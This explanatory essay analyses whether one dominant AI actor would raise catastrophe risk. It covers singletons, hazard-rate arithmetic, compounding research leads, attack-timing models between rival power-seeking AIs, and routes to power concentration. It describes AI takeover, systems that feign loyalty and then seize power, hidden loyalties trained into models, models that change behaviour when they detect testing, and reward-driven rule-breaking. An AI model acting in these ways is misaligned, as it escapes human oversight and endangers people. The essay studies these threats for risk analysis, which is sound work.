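# One dominant AI actor and the risk of catastrophe

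## What a singleton is and what a hazard rate measures

A dominant AI actor is a company, a government, a small group of people or an AI system whose lead in AI is so large that no rival or coalition of rivals can keep it in check. Nobody holds such a position today. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. But several American developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, and one developer or country might succeed well before the others. Researchers disagree about whether having one dominant AI actor would make catastrophe more or less likely than having several rivals.

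Two ideas make that disagreement easier to follow. The singleton, a concept from philosophy, is the extreme case of dominance. The hazard rate comes from survival analysis and gives "more likely" a definite meaning.

### Singletons and lesser kinds of dominance

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In his definition, the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

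The definition leaves open who decides and how. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), provided nothing else was strong enough to threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom also counted cases with no central office, such as every advanced culture coming to accept the same basic values, or one self-enforcing moral code spreading to everyone. A singleton could contain a vast number of people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine in charge might stay almost invisible while it enforced a few background conditions such as security.

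World government is therefore only one type of singleton, and a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. On Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He also thought that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

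Writers on AI usually use the term "decisive strategic advantage", from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to explain how a technological lead could produce a singleton. It means a lead in technology and other areas large enough to achieve complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defined it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every move an opponent could make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on what other governments might fear from an American lead in AI, requires the holder to be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and adds that it must be able to keep that position indefinitely. A lead of a few months would not meet this condition unless the leader could make it permanent.

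The capability needed for a decisive strategic advantage also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI system that could destroy civilisation but would not survive doing so has no decisive strategic advantage, yet it could still cause a catastrophe. So the absence of a dominant actor does not by itself make the world safe.

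An actor with such an advantage may also not use it to become a singleton. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb until 1949, and it did not become one. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts how a postwar plan that would have secured American dominance for a generation collapsed once Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote his own on the Security Council. The article also reports Bostrom's worry that much of what holds people back in that position would not hold back an AI. For instance, an AI might be more willing than people are to stake everything it has on an even chance of doubling it.

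"Dominance" is the looser term, and it covers cases like a company that nobody can check but that does not set taxes or borders. A full singleton is the extreme case of dominance. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several actors have AI of comparable power. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, something such as a treaty stops every AI short of a decisive strategic advantage, but a singleton could still emerge later if the balance shifted. Takahashi also describes an "ecosystem" of many interdependent AI agents that people could no more switch off than they could the power grid. Nobody dominates in that world, but it is far from clear that humans are in charge of it.

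*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize a state. If that state led the world in AI, and fast progress had given it extreme superiority over other countries, the same people could also take control of the rest of the world and become the dominant actor.

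The remaining candidate is an AI system that nobody controls. People usually imagine this happening through misalignment, in which the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The human and AI cases can overlap. Forethought describes a coup whose leader relies on AI systems that only appear loyal and later take power for themselves.

### Hazard rates and the multiplier

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use hazard rates for deaths and engineers for breakdowns. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses one for an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

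Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard, written H, is the sum of the twelve monthly hazards, or 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during the year is a little lower, about 11 percent, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier month.

The exact relation comes from multiplying chances of survival. Cut the year into very short slices. The chance of getting through a slice with a tiny hazard h is 1 − h, which is almost exactly e^(−h). Multiplying all the slices together adds up the exponents, so the chance of getting through the whole period is e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

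P = 1 − e^(−H)

P is nearly equal to H when H is small, but falls further below it as H grows. A hazard of 1 percent a month for ten years gives an H of 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and a P of about 70 percent.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic study of technology and survival, plots the hazard rate over time and treats cumulative risk as the area under the curve. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if that area is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep growing safer. Even a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds up to an H of 1 over a thousand years, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. A singleton that lasted forever would need a hazard rate that kept falling towards zero.

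Hazards also come in two kinds, which Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence*. A state hazard builds up for as long as a condition lasts, while a step hazard belongs to a particular transition. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) illustrates both with a patient who has severe heart disease and is considering bypass surgery. Each day without the operation adds a small risk of death, while the operation carries a larger risk all at once.

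As a made-up example, if the disease kills 1 percent of patients a month and the operation kills 5 percent, then waiting five months is about as dangerous as having the operation. A patient who waits five months and then has the operation takes both risks, which makes sense only if the wait brings a better surgeon or a safer method.

In Gan's model, AI carries both state hazard and step hazard. State hazard accrues for each month that a model of a given capability is in the world. Step hazard accrues with each gain in capability and depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard, unless people use the extra time to make the steps safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the arrival of the first superintelligence as one large step. Total risk rises sharply and then probably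 levels off, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent all later ones.

Living under a dominant actor is likewise a state, and one actor's rise to dominance is a step. The rise could be very dangerous even if the world would be fairly safe afterwards. 80,000 Hours argues that the process of concentrating power could raise the stakes of competition and push powerful actors into riskier bets because they fear losing out.

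The hazard multiplier, written m, is the hazard rate under dominance divided by the hazard rate without it. If m is 2, dominance doubles the hazard rate at each moment, and if m is 0.5, dominance halves it. Nobody has measured m, so any figure for it is an assumption or the output of a model that rests on assumptions.

Doubling the hazard does not double the probability of catastrophe, except when the probability is small to begin with:

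| Cumulative hazard without dominance | Probability of catastrophe | Cumulative hazard if m = 2 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.12 | 11% | 0.24 | 21% |
| 0.65 | 48% | 1.30 | 73% |
| 1.39 | 75% | 2.77 | 94% |

When m is 2, the exponent doubles, so the chance of survival is squared. In the third row it falls from about 52 percent to 27 percent. The last row starts from a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if development runs at full speed, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Doubling the exponent raises that probability by only a quarter, but it doubles a starting probability of 1 percent. Two people who agree on how dominance changes the hazard can therefore report very different effects on the final probability.

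### What counts as a catastrophe

The value of m also depends on which events go into the hazard. Three outcomes matter for the question of dominance:

- human extinction
- permanent loss of human control to AI
- permanent rule by a tiny group of people

Gan counts only the loss of control, while Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future. They separate these because evidence for one is not evidence for another. On their definition, people could be disempowered while remaining alive and even prosperous.

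Few people would dispute that extinction belongs on such a list, but permanent rule by a few is much more contentious. The case for including it is that a bad enough future can be about as great a loss as having no future. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a philosopher's survey of the possible definitions, includes the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this a "world in chains", a phrase that *AI acceleration* recalls.

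Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* goes further and argues that a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover, because today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than humans do. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since an AI system that had just taken over the world would hardly be typical.

80,000 Hours lists some reasons why such a future might still turn out all right, though it does not find them especially convincing. AI might create so much wealth that people without any political power would live better than the richest people do now. Rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor and torture. The people in power might also be decent. On Greaves's description, a permanent but kind dictatorship might not be a catastrophe, because most people in it would live well, but someone who thinks political power matters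 in itself would still count it as one.

A further difficulty, which Greaves notes, is that an observer just after a takeover could not know for certain that it would last. If the regime fell after thirty years, it would have been terrible but perhaps not a catastrophe, so calling it a catastrophe on the first day means predicting that it will last. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to take that prediction seriously: once AI does the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings lose their force, and AI systems could go on serving a dictator's values after the dictator had died.

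The definition of catastrophe matters more for dominance than for most other risks. If permanent rule by a few people counts, some forms of dominance are catastrophes by definition, which raises m even before accidents or war are considered. If only extinction counts, the same dictatorship might be classed as safe.

There are three main views of how dominance by one AI actor affects the risk of catastrophe. The first is that dominance raises the risk, because a single system is a single point of failure and, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues, there is no backup if its alignment is subtly wrong. The second is that dominance lowers the risk, because rivals race, fight and fail to coordinate in ways that a single well-aligned system would avoid. The third is that the number of actors matters less than who the dominant one is, how it became dominant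 and what can still restrain it.

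## What a world with one dominant AI actor would look like, and how it could come about

People who need protection from AI increasingly get it from other AI. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares this to police officers needing cars because criminals have them, in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). AI systems now find so many flaws in important software that developers rely on AI to patch them in time. Auditors may soon need AI to catch fraud that happens too fast for people to follow. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, the police would need drones too, and every army would depend on AI to defend against other armies' AI.

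Relying on AI for protection from AI is tolerable while several suppliers sell systems of about the same quality. A bank that distrusts one supplier's system can pay another supplier to check it. If one supplier dominates, that check is worth little, because the weaker system misses whatever the stronger one can hide. Cotra gives the example of having to rely entirely on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for protection from Claude.

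### A world that runs on one supplier's AI

Elections could still take place, and courts and ministries could stay open. A police chief would still give orders, but the systems carrying them out would come from one company. If the company had trained those systems to put its chief executive first, they would follow official orders only as long as the chief executive agreed. Cotra likens this to a government full of foreign double agents. The company might never have to threaten anyone, since an army that relied on the company's AI for defence could hardly shut it down.

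The leading company might also keep its AI systems for its own use. Many people expect the leading AI projects to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade, according to 80,000 Hours. Cotra thinks a company with sole use of such a workforce could plausibly develop weapons that threaten the American military, and do so quickly. Outsiders would have trouble predicting this because they couldn't buy or test the systems.

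A company could end up in this position out of concern for safety. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that many no longer believe the strongest internal models are safe to release. But a company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to sell becomes the only one that can use it.

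Dominance could arrive slowly and without much protest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a scenario in which America still holds elections, and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the best material benefits. People accept this because they are getting rich. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else reads and believes.

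CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes a similar story about companies. CFG sorts its scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and by whether one actor or many develop the most advanced systems. In the "Big AI" scenario, people come to depend on AI assistants for planning, writing and companionship. A wave of deepfakes then pushes the United States towards restricting open models, investors demand closed ones, and a few firms take over the market. In one of its two endings, those firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them.

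CFG wrote these stories to test policies against, so they aren't evidence of what is likely. "Big AI" ends with a handful of firms, which amount to one dominant actor only if they act together. If they still compete, a government can play one off against another.

### How a lead of months becomes a lead in capability

Cotra says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other in AI development for the last couple of years, and that their products are fairly interchangeable. She thinks one of them could still end up far ahead even if its lead in months did not grow.

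Cotra's argument is based on the use of AI to do AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which in turn produces better AI. Once this loop is running fast, three months contain much more progress than they do now, so a rival three months behind is much further behind in capability. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that whichever company is ahead around the time AI systems match people at AI research will gain such a lead. The size of the gap depends heavily on how fast the loop runs.

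If AI progress sped up, a lead of the same number of months would become a larger lead in capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. As a rough estimate, a three-month lead at that pace means a time horizon 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as long. If progress were ten times faster, the doubling time would be 0.36 months, and the same lead would mean a time horizon about 320 times as long.

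| Lead over the nearest rival | Today's pace | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 5.7 | 320 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 32 | 100,000 |

The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If a rival were at 27 hours, a leader three months ahead would be at about 48 hours at today's pace. If progress were ten times faster, the same three-month lead would put the leader at roughly 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

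The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and nobody has observed one. Task length is also only a proxy for power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and being able to do four years of programming unaided does not by itself give a system command of an army or ownership of a chip factory. The table shows how quickly a gap can open, but it gives no threshold at which the leader becomes dominant.

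A lead in AI research may be self-reinforcing. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic on "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train the same model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of computing power do the work of 100. Multipliers stack, so two fourfold discoveries let a company's chips do sixteen times as much work. Anthropic calls the resulting advantage "hard to replicate" and expects Claude to find new multipliers by itself. Anthropic has an incentive to say this about its own discoveries, but the arithmetic behind the advantage holds as long as they stay secret.

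A company with more computing power can also get ahead of rivals whose models are equally good. James Tillman's essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) discusses models that keep doing better on a task as they use more computing power, well beyond what they used on any one task in training. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only in the last twelve months, and perhaps only in some fields. If it works well, a company might sensibly use 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing power on one important problem as it used on any single problem in training. One such problem is finding more efficient ways to train AI, and the company with the most chips could devote the most computing power to it.

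The loop may also run more slowly than the most dramatic accounts assume. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which capability would grow towards infinity by a fixed date, and finds it harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Whether growth could be that fast depends on the "generation time", the time one cycle of the loop takes.

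Suppose each trip doubles capability. If every trip takes six months, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If the trips take six months, then three, then six weeks, and keep halving, infinitely many fit into one year. An experiment or training run that cannot take less than a week would break that pattern. Forethought also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Under that kind of growth, a fixed lead in months would still become a widening lead in capability, so Cotra's argument doesn't depend on capability reaching infinity.

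### Whether the leader wins outright

A large lead is not yet dominance, because rivals may catch up or combine. The Singleton Attractor simulations (2026) seem to show that neither would help. Their maker, ninjahawk, in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, concludes that competition between self-improving agents always ends with one of them on top. Each simulated agent has a capability S, which grows according to the equation

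dS/dt = S^(1 − β)

When β is positive, returns diminish and growth is slower than exponential. When β is zero, growth is exponential. When β is negative, growth speeds up so much that S reaches infinity in finite time. In the simulations, β turns negative once an agent passes a certain level of capability. More capable agents also get a larger share of the available resources.

In 200 trials with ten agents, the agent that started ahead won every time. Random shocks sometimes changed which agent won, but one agent still won every trial. At the highest level of noise, the early leader won 47 percent of trials and another agent won the rest. Even when two agents had entirely separate resources, one finished about 1,100 times ahead of the other.

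Alliances failed because their members divided the resources they won. Eight agents that pooled their strength against a single rival obtained 88 percent of all resources. Each member then had only 11 percent to grow with, while the rival had 12 percent, so the rival crossed the threshold first. Only a full merger would have stopped it, and that would also have produced a single dominant agent.

Most of this follows from letting β turn negative. Take two agents that do not compete for anything, one of them 10 percent ahead at the start, and solve the equation for three values of β:

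| β | What happens to the 10 percent lead |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | It shrinks to about 2 percent after 10 units of time |
| 0 | It stays at 10 percent |
| −0.3 | The leader is about 3,000 times ahead after 3.23 units of time |

Whether AI research has accelerating returns is an open question. A simulation that assumes it does has already assumed most of its conclusion, and cannot help settle that question.

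In the last row, the leader's capability becomes infinite at about 3.24 units of time and the follower's at about 3.33. The follower travels along the same curve just behind the leader. No real system has infinite capability, so there must be a ceiling, and a follower with its own resources would reach it shortly after the leader and draw level again. Ninjahawk counts a tenfold lead in capability as the arrival of a singleton. But a singleton in Bostrom's sense must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, and an agent that is ten times more capable for a week may or may not be able to do that.

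So the outcome depends on what the leader can do to the follower before the follower catches up. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model exactly this in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine two AI systems that seek power on their own account, one of which starts later than the other. An "attack" is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has not yet prepared a defence. Three lengths of time decide the outcome:

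- A, the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack
- D, the time the follower needs to prepare a defence
- L, the follower's lag behind the leader

The leader wins if the time its attack takes (A) is shorter than the follower's lag (L) plus the time the follower needs to build a defence (D), or A < L + D. If an attack takes 30 days, the lag is 15 days and a defence takes 3, the follower is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the lag is 60 days, the follower isn't ready until day 63, and the leader wins. The time an AI needs to become capable doesn't affect the result, because it is the same for both systems in the model.

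Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more. In another of their examples the three times vary at random around averages of 15 for the lag, 30 for an attack and 3 for a defence, and the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3 percent. Changing nothing except the average lag in that example gives these results:

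| Average lag | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 35 | 97% |

In the model, a modest change in the lag shifts the outcome from both sides almost certainly surviving to one almost certainly winning. The leading companies are a few months apart, which is a long lag if an attack takes days but a short one if it takes years. Confident predictions therefore depend on estimates of attack time that nobody can currently check.

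In research on cybersecurity, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use as a guide, the attacker has the advantage when both sides invest little. If each side looks for one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in through the one the defender missed. The advantage may pass to the defender once it invests enough to find and fix nearly every flaw.

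An AI that could win might still hold back, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let each system weigh the value of winning against the harm it would suffer from failing. In a made-up example, a successful attack scores 100, leaving the rival alone scores 50 and a failed attack scores 0. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50 percent. If the rival could retaliate so severely that failure scores −400, the chance has to be above 90 percent. If failing is no worse than leaving the rival alone, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack almost always unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

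More competitors make a single winner less likely in this model. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 59 percent chance of beating all five, if the contests are independent. It must also divide its resources between them. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself, since a rival that is secretly ahead may strike first. Secrecy among AI companies could therefore discourage attacks, although it also makes a dominant actor harder to notice.

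The attack in these models does not have to be violent. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" and lock its rivals out of space. SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it, a choice that the simplest version of the timing model leaves out.

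### What keeps several actors in the race

The lead among public models currently changes hands within weeks, and no company has stayed well ahead of the others for long. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October 2026. Three weeks later it reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google's next model ranked third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

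However, public rankings leave out models that companies haven't released. According to Axios, both Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The gap between two companies' best models could therefore be much wider or narrower than the rankings show, and outsiders would have little way to tell.

China is further behind. Its developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and these trail the leading American models by some months. The gap in computing power looks wider. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The figure compares only two sites, so it is weak evidence about the national totals, but it suggests that Chinese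 developers would struggle to match a leader that could turn extra computing power directly into more capable AI.

American export rules may widen the gap. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases if it loses access to that computing power entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). That would be double its present interval.

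Followers have a great advantage because copying is cheaper than inventing. They can hire the leader's researchers, study its products and train their own models on the output of its models. In one of CFG's scenarios, rivals learn the secrets behind a company's breakthrough by poaching its staff, and an open-weight developer matches the breakthrough four months later. This openness prevents dominance, but nobody can take the weights back once they are on the internet. Hackers then strip out the safeguards, which leads to a wave of automated cyberattacks.

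Open-weight models also give customers an alternative to the dominant supplier. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese models. A company that can run its own model does not depend on one supplier for everyday work. But if open-weight models were far weaker than the leader's best system, the company would still depend on the leader for protection against that system.

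Rivals can keep up by copying most easily while progress is slow enough to follow and the leader sells its models. At today's pace, a copy that arrives four months late is nearly as good as the original. If progress were ten times faster, the same delay would span more than eleven doublings. Rivals also have much less to copy from a model that the leader uses only internally.

Even in ninjahawk's simulations, frequent new entrants also made the incumbent less likely to survive. When new agents arrived at a rate of one every four units of time, the incumbent survived in 88 percent of trials. At one per unit it survived in 48 percent, and at about six per unit it never did. New entrants have this effect only until some agent crosses the threshold into accelerating growth. About three units of time after that, a challenger would have to start with a million times the incumbent's original capability.

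Governments can also intervene against a leading AI company, and a company that must withdraw its best products when a government orders it to is not dominant. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the case.

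A government with the power to intervene may still fail to monitor AI companies. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes a White House lunch on 29 September at which the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. An arrangement like this would do little to reveal a company that was secretly pulling ahead of its rivals.

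### Which routes look likeliest

Any forecast of who might end up in charge depends heavily on how much weight it gives governments. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay published in Forethought's newsletter in November, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

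Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and two routes are the largest:

- an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI
- the head of government of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company

Company leaders rank lower mainly because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In the second large route, the government doesn't stop the company, because the person who should be restraining it is its partner. The government contributes legal authority and the use of force, and the company contributes the AI.

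The June withdrawal supports the view that governments have the means to stop a company. It is less clear whether they would see the danger in time. Cotra's argument implies that a company could go from slightly ahead to far ahead within months, possibly with models that no official has tested. By then the police and the army might already depend on the company. Someone convinced by this argument would put the figure for company leaders above 8 percent.

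The autocratic route faces a different obstacle in late 2026. China has far less computing power than the United States, although it has abundant energy. The Forethought podcast treats it as a serious possibility that China could pull ahead in a later phase, when AI and robots rapidly expand industry and factories matter more than having the best model. On that view, the autocratic route depends on how long the American lead in chips lasts and whether that lead is decisive before industrial capacity starts to matter more.

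If a company did get past its government, it would be poorly prepared to rule. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) might grow into a world government. Companies did not design their boards to restrain political power, and the boards are untested in that role. An AI that answered to the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. One that answered to the company's governing bodies would be somewhat safer, but the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers that a government lead the first such project, although *Paths to extreme power concentration* estimates that most of the danger comes from heads of government.

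The 23 percent figure mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges around it. It is also conditional on two assumptions, so someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that both would hold would get less than 12 percent from this source.

The 23 percent estimate is also not the probability that one actor becomes dominant. A country that led the world in AI but kept its elections and courts would be dominant, yet it would not count toward the estimate. Two rival dictators with a few advisers each could count toward it even if neither was dominant. The estimate excludes cases in which a misaligned AI takes power for itself, because it assumes that people have already solved alignment.

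## The view that dominance raises the risk

Many researchers prefer several rival AI developers to one that nobody can check. They worry about a flaw in the dominant system, a seizure of power by whoever controls it, mistakes that no outsider can correct, and a war to stop the leader before its lead becomes permanent. Some of these dangers are step hazards, which arise during the rise to dominance, and others are state hazards, which persist as long as the dominance does.

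### A flaw in the only system that matters

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligent systems are safer than one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of being safe. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people could get by as small states do, by joining coalitions with stronger allies.

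How much safer ten systems are than one depends on how many friendly systems humanity needs. The table shows the chance that people have enough protection in each case, assuming that each system's values are independent of the others'.

| Chance that any one system is aligned | One system | Ten systems, if one aligned system is enough | Ten systems, if it takes three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 7% |
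| 30% | 30% | 97% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 95% |

If one aligned system can protect everybody, ten systems are much safer than one. If protection takes three aligned systems, ten are safer than one only when each system is fairly likely to be aligned. When that chance is 10 percent, a single system is slightly safer. This is a problem for the argument, because people who think alignment is very hard tend to be most afraid of a single misaligned system.

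A bigger weakness is the assumption of independence. AI companies train their models by similar methods, on much of the same text, and hire from the same small pool of researchers. A flaw in the shared method would appear in all ten systems, which would then be no safer than one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the ten systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, and a 20 percent chance that they are independent. The chance that at least one is aligned then drops from 65 percent to 21 percent. That is still about twice the 10 percent chance for a single system, but a much smaller advantage than in the thought experiment.

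The systems might also collude against people, or fight each other for so long that people become casualties, a danger Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. And if one hostile system could do irreparable damage by itself, each additional system would add another chance of such damage.

Having several systems does give humanity a chance to try again. People hardly ever get a new technology right without watching earlier versions fail. A researcher asked in 2015 to make today's chatbots safe would barely have known where to start, having never seen one. Developers learned how by releasing weak models, seeing what went wrong and training better ones. They could continue this way if there were many systems of similar strength, because a better system would soon replace a bad one. But if one system took control of everything, developers could replace it only if it allowed them to.

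Building a singleton is an all-or-nothing bet. A developer who expects the winner to take everything also has a strong reason to hurry and to spend only as much time on safety as its lead allows.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI systems that design their own successors. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They point out that developers cannot rehearse the later stages of this process at full scale without risking the disaster they want to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if people start the process at full speed with the best existing safeguards.

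The developer's own tests may not reveal the flaw. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. They also point to models that, to get a reward, knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them. Without rivals of equal ability, nobody can check the developer's results independently.

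The best reply to this view is that a developer with a secure lead has time to be careful. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would have no competitive reason to skimp on safety. It could spend a year on tests that a company in a close race would skip.

But this reply applies only to a leader that is already secure. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that reaching that position would be the dangerous part. To overpower every other army and AI system, the leader's AI would have to improve faster than anyone could follow. Methods of control that worked on the earlier system might fail on one thousands of times more capable, and the developer would have very little time to invent new ones. So the leader could slow down only after the period when caution mattered most.

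This makes the danger mainly a step hazard, concentrated around the first system strong enough to dominate. Some state hazard remains afterwards, because every later upgrade could introduce a new flaw. The catastrophe would be permanent loss of human control to AI, and perhaps extinction.

### Workers who never refuse

Even if AI systems are fully aligned with their controllers, a controller could use them to become a tyrant. Until now, even dictators have needed many people to fight, administer and work for them, and those people can refuse orders, stall, leak documents or desert. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this limit on power by taking over their jobs. The study identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

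Singular loyalty means AI workers answer to one person or a small group instead of to the law. This could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country under military pressure buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists they obey his orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots' behaviour in a crisis depends partly on how they happen to resolve conflicts between the two.

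A better rule would be hard to write because heads of state have legitimate authority over armies, and an AI system may not know enough about a situation to judge whether an order is legal. Even courts and ministers may disagree about this in a constitutional crisis. A commander with much better AI advisers could also search for a legal argument that persuades the robots to go along, even if human soldiers might dismiss it.

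A chief executive could order the company's AI workers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would help design later generations and pass the loyalty on, and the company would eventually sell the resulting models to the army. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but so far the objectives have been simple and easy to find.

Detection methods will improve too, and 80,000 Hours mentions that the training data might reveal the scheme. But auditors need access to that data, and a company far ahead of its rivals may have the only AI good enough to examine it. An army that buys from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends, is much harder to capture this way.

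Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most powerful AI. One project might pull ahead of the others, and access might also narrow inside that project. For example, the company may restrict models with dangerous abilities for good safety reasons, while its chief executive demands unrestricted use. Once AI systems do the research, most human staff no longer need access to the best models, and fewer people are around to notice anything wrong.

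Forethought estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, if AI had by then become as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by a factor of ten thousand. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. A company with 100 million AI researchers would have five times as many, and its leaders could put them all to work on weapons, hacking and political strategy without telling anyone.

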